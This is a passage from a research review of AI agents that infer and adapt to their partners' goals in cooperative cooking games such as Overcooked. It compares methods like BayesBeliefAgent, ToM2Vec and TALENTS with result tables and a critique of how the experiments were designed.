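- The skill it considered most probable has stayed the same for three updates.
- That skill had a probability of at least 65%.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill of its own.
- At least six steps have passed since its last interruption.

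The language model then receives the updated belief and chooses a new skill.

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in a version of Overcooked where the cooks make burritos. Its partners were 12 trained agents with different preferences, such as liking to plate food but avoiding washing up. Each partner belonged to one of three groups, based on whether its preferences were about logistics, cooking or fetching ingredients. The study used GPT-4o as the main planner and GPT-5.2 as a check. OpenAI has since released stronger models than either.

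To measure how often an agent fails to act on what it knows about its partner, the researchers first listed which roles complement each other. They then counted how often the agent correctly identified its partner's skill but chose or continued a skill that didn't complement it, as a share of all the decisions where its identification was correct. They compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, a language-model planner that doesn't interrupt a skill when its partner changes.

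| Kitchen and agent | Partner's skill identified | Correct belief not acted on | Complementary skill within three steps of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, BayesBeliefAgent | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Open, ProAgent | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Ring, BayesBeliefAgent | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Ring, ProAgent | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Forced Coordination, BayesBeliefAgent | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Forced Coordination, ProAgent | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

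The two agents predicted their partners equally well, but in the Open kitchen BayesBeliefAgent failed to act on a correct belief half as often as the second agent. However, the paper is inconsistent about what the second agent was. An appendix describes it as BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off, and the differences reported there for that version match these figures exactly. If the appendix is right, equal accuracy would be expected because both agents used the same Bayesian method, and interruption alone would explain why BayesBeliefAgent failed less often to act on correct beliefs.

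The effect on rewards was less consistent. This table shows average rewards in the Open and Ring kitchens. The agents that use a language model use GPT-4o, and GAMMA and TALENTS were trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Open, logistics | Open, cooking | Open, fetching | Ring, logistics | Ring, cooking | Ring, fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 732 | 388 | 549 | 313 | 161 | 271 |
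| BayesBeliefAgent | 1,533 | 337 | 1,420 | 663 | 231 | 506 |
| GAMMA | 1,189 | 360 | 692 | 1,124 | 649 | 864 |
| TALENTS | 1,212 | 398 | 1,101 | 1,019 | 935 | 1,237 |

BayesBeliefAgent more than doubled ProAgent's reward with two groups of partners in the Open kitchen, but did worse with the partners who had cooking preferences. It effectively failed in the Forced Coordination kitchen, earning between 9 and 18 points. Counting that kitchen, GAMMA and TALENTS each beat it in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and group. Changing the planner to GPT-5.2 raised the reward in some combinations and lowered it in others.

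With logistics partners in the Open kitchen, an agent without the belief earned a reward of 1,080. Giving the belief to the language model raised this to 1,190, using it only to trigger interruptions raised it to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533. The belief therefore seems more useful for deciding when to replan than as extra information for the planner. But across seven settings, adding interruptions clearly raised the reward in only two.

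Interruptions were also rare, at about two per episode, so the size of the gain is puzzling. A skill times out after 30 steps, so two interruptions free at most 60 of the episode's 2,400 steps, yet the average reward rose by 343. A well-timed interruption may prevent longer coordination problems later. The real effect could also be much smaller, since the 95% interval for the gain is 75 to 601.

Simpler rules for deciding when to replan did about as well, but triggered far more replanning. Replanning at regular intervals earned 1,490 with 43 replans per episode, and asking a second language model whether to replan earned 1,480 with 119. With standard deviations of around 400, these rewards are indistinguishable from the contradiction test's 1,533. With cooking partners in the Open kitchen, regular replanning did better, earning 515 to BayesBeliefAgent's 337. The main benefit of the contradiction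 test is therefore saving computation, which matters much more for a robot that waits several seconds for each answer from a language model than for one that gets its answers instantly.

### Matching a specialist to the partner

An agent can make better use of what it knows about a partner if it has already learned how to respond to that kind of partner. Ni and colleagues use this approach in a method called Theory-of-Mind-based best-response selection. They argue that an agent trained with many partners at once tends to learn a compromise that works moderately well with all of them, so their agent has several specialist policies and chooses one after watching its partner.

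They begin by training ten pairs of cooks with randomly varied rewards. To find out which pairs have similar strategies, they exchange partners and compare the scores:

similarity(A, B) = (score of A's first cook with B's second + score of B's first cook with A's second) / (score of pair A + score of pair B)

If two pairs each earn 200 points with their original partners and 150 after swapping partners, their similarity is 300/400, or 0.75. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs and determines the number of groups. For each group, the researchers then train one policy that works well with its members.

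To choose among these specialists, the agent uses neural networks that predict which of 44 things the partner intends to do, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. One network was trained on all the groups and bases its predictions on what this partner has done so far. Each of the others was trained on only one group and predicts what a member of that group would intend, whoever the partner is. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have differed least from the general network's.

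With ten new partners, this agent did at least as well in six of seven kitchens as a single policy trained with all the training partners. When the agents could see only part of the kitchen, it did at least as well in all seven. Its average score was the highest of the methods tested in both conditions. Removing the clusters or the selection step lowered the score. Varying the number of clusters from two to five made little difference, as did replacing the 44 intentions with a much shorter list. In the hardest kitchen, increasing the number of training partners from 5 to 75 helped the specialists more than it helped the single policy.

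One rival method chose its specialist by Bayesian updating. It matched the actions of the new partner's original teammate more often than Ni and colleagues' method did, but received a lower average reward. Agreement with an ideal partner is therefore also an imperfect measure of teamwork, probably because a few decisions matter much more than the rest.

The test doesn't show whether the agent can keep up with a partner who changes. All ten new partners were trained agents with fixed policies, and nobody tested the agent with people. The selection rule adds up the differences from the start of the episode, so it could be slow to respond to a change. The researchers tried limiting the sum to a recent window, but only with the same fixed partners.

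### Predicting a partner's thoughts as numbers

A description in words tends to commit an agent to one account of its partner, such as "the other cook is going to fetch a plate." *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, October 2026) proposed training a language model to represent its partner's likely thoughts as lists of numbers, which can hold several possibilities at once.

During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B play together, and one writes out its reasoning before acting. The method summarises this text in ten vectors, taken from the model's internal activity at the beginning, the end and eight points in between. The other copy learns to produce the same vectors without seeing its partner's reasoning, and receives no reward for playing well. After training, the agent generates ten such vectors before each decision and uses them when reasoning about what to do.

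The table shows average scores in three Overcooked kitchens. The last column shows how often each agent correctly identified which of six sub-tasks its partner was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Score | Partner's sub-task identified |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 | 53.0% |
| Told to think about its partner | 96.4 | 55.0% |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | 59.3% |
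| Adapts its order of theory of mind to the partner | 98.9 | 60.3% |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 62.3% |
| Told its partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 | not tested |

The bottom row suggests that perfect knowledge of the partner would add roughly 23 points to this model's score. ToM2Vec gained 12 of those points. It identified its partner's sub-task only slightly more often than the adaptive agent did, but its advantage in score was much larger. The vectors may contain details that the multiple-choice question doesn't measure, or they may be easier for the model to use than words.

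Sivakumaran and colleagues also checked whether the vectors concern the partner. The partner started in the middle of a kitchen, with onions to the west and plates to the east, and walked towards one of them. As it approached the plates, the agent's vectors made thoughts about plates more probable and thoughts about onions less probable, as expected if the agent is revising its view of the partner.

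The trained agent also worked well with unfamiliar models. It scored 17.3 points more than the untrained version when paired with GPT-5.4, and about 8 points more with Gemma-4. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, the score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. The share of negotiation games that ended in agreement rose from 62% to 71%, but with 100 games this difference was not statistically significant. Stronger models than any of these have since been released, and a more capable agent might gain less because it already responds better to its partner.

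Every partner in these tests was a language model. The training needs a partner's written reasoning, which people don't provide. It is unknown whether vectors learned from one model's reasoning would help an agent anticipate a person.

### Whether an agent needs explicit goal inference

All these methods may be unnecessary, because an agent that has practised with enough different partners might adapt to a new one without a list of goals or Bayes' rule. Riemer and colleagues accept this in principle, since their definition of functional theory of mind requires only that the agent respond well.

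Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) offer the most direct evidence in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained a neural network with a memory to cook with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. They rewarded it only for cooking, mainly for finished soups and, early in training, also for steps such as putting onions in the pot. Nothing in its design made it track its partner's abilities. Even so, the researchers could read a new partner's speed at each job from the network's memory, and their readings became more accurate as the episode went on. When they replaced the partner halfway through with one who had the opposite strengths, soup production recovered.

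This happened mainly when the agent could decide which job its partner did. An agent that couldn't decide this stored much less about its partner's speed, even though it had trained with the same variety of partners. So an agent seems to learn about its partner when the knowledge changes what it should do, which fits the medic's calculation at the start.

The experiment, however, concerns abilities rather than goals. The agent could order its partner to prepare ingredients or serve soup, so it never had to work out what the partner was trying to do, as it would with a person who chooses their own jobs.

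Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from people. In November 2026 they reported on an agent that had practised with many partners in many randomly generated kitchens. During training it also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on what its partner does, but it doesn't calculate a probability for each goal. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. Teams with the new agent scored highest in both, although it had never trained in either and four of the other agents had. Players also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

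This shows that an agent can be a good partner to people without explicit goal inference. The agent may still have some model of its partner, because removing the prediction task lowered its scores with unfamiliar AI partners, and its internal activity reflected how skilled a partner was. None of the five rivals kept an explicit belief over goals either, so the experiment didn't test whether such a belief would have helped.

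Two trained agents beat BayesBeliefAgent in most settings, but this doesn't show that implicit adaptation works better, because TALENTS, the stronger of the two overall, tracks its partner explicitly. As Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, a neural network learns from recordings of many agents to represent their strategies, and a clustering algorithm divides these into types. The agent then trains to respond to each type. When it meets a new partner, it compares the partner's actions with what each type would do and updates its estimate of the partner's type. It always leaves some weight on every type in case the partner changes, much as a hidden Markov update does.

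Like TALENTS, GAMMA trains with partners that a neural network generates, but it doesn't estimate the new partner's type. Both agents used the same kitchens and training algorithm. TALENTS earned more in six of the nine combinations of kitchen and group, and averaged about 984 to GAMMA's 813 in the Open and Ring kitchens. They also generate their training partners differently, so the explicit estimate may not account for all of this advantage.

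Training therefore seems to matter more than whether the inference is explicit, at least where there is time to train. The trained agents had learned good responses in advance, whereas BayesBeliefAgent relied on a language model to generate one. Explicit inference is most useful where training is impossible. The agent in the study by Lim and colleagues could play with people without any training. A designer can also inspect an explicit belief. Mirsky and colleagues consider this an advantage because it exposes inconsistencies and records the evidence behind each conclusion. If the medic keeps going to the wrong room, the designer can check whether it misjudged the explorer or ignored a correct judgement.

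### Partners who change strategy partway through

An agent has the most reason to keep updating its belief about a partner when the partner changes during the task. An earlier paper on TALENTS, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), tested this by replacing a simulated partner's policy halfway through an episode. A version of the agent that didn't allow for change became so sure of the partner's original strategy that it never recovered, and its reward dropped in the second half.

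People may change gradually or for only a few steps, often because of something the agent has done, which makes them harder to adapt to than simulated partners. Several studies let people and agents play together for long enough to adapt. *CooT* (2025) tests an agent that learns from the record of its games with its current partner. In its study, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents. Half preferred CooT, and many said that its coordination improved over the rounds. *NestRL* (2026), which trains agents for mutual adaptation, has each person play ten short episodes with each agent.

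These designs can show that a team improves, but an agent may improve just by learning a person's steady habits. No published experiment appears to have people switch strategy at a known moment while an agent tries to follow them. Goel and colleagues leave partners who switch strategy to future work. The betting game of Diaconescu and colleagues gave people reasons to change sides, but both players were human.

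Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Partway through a game, the experimenter could privately ask one cook to stop chopping and start washing plates, then count how many steps the agent takes to move to a job that complements the new one. Half the participants could play with an agent that updates its belief, and the other half with an identical agent whose belief stays fixed after the first minute. Some participants should receive no request, so the experimenter can also count false alarms.
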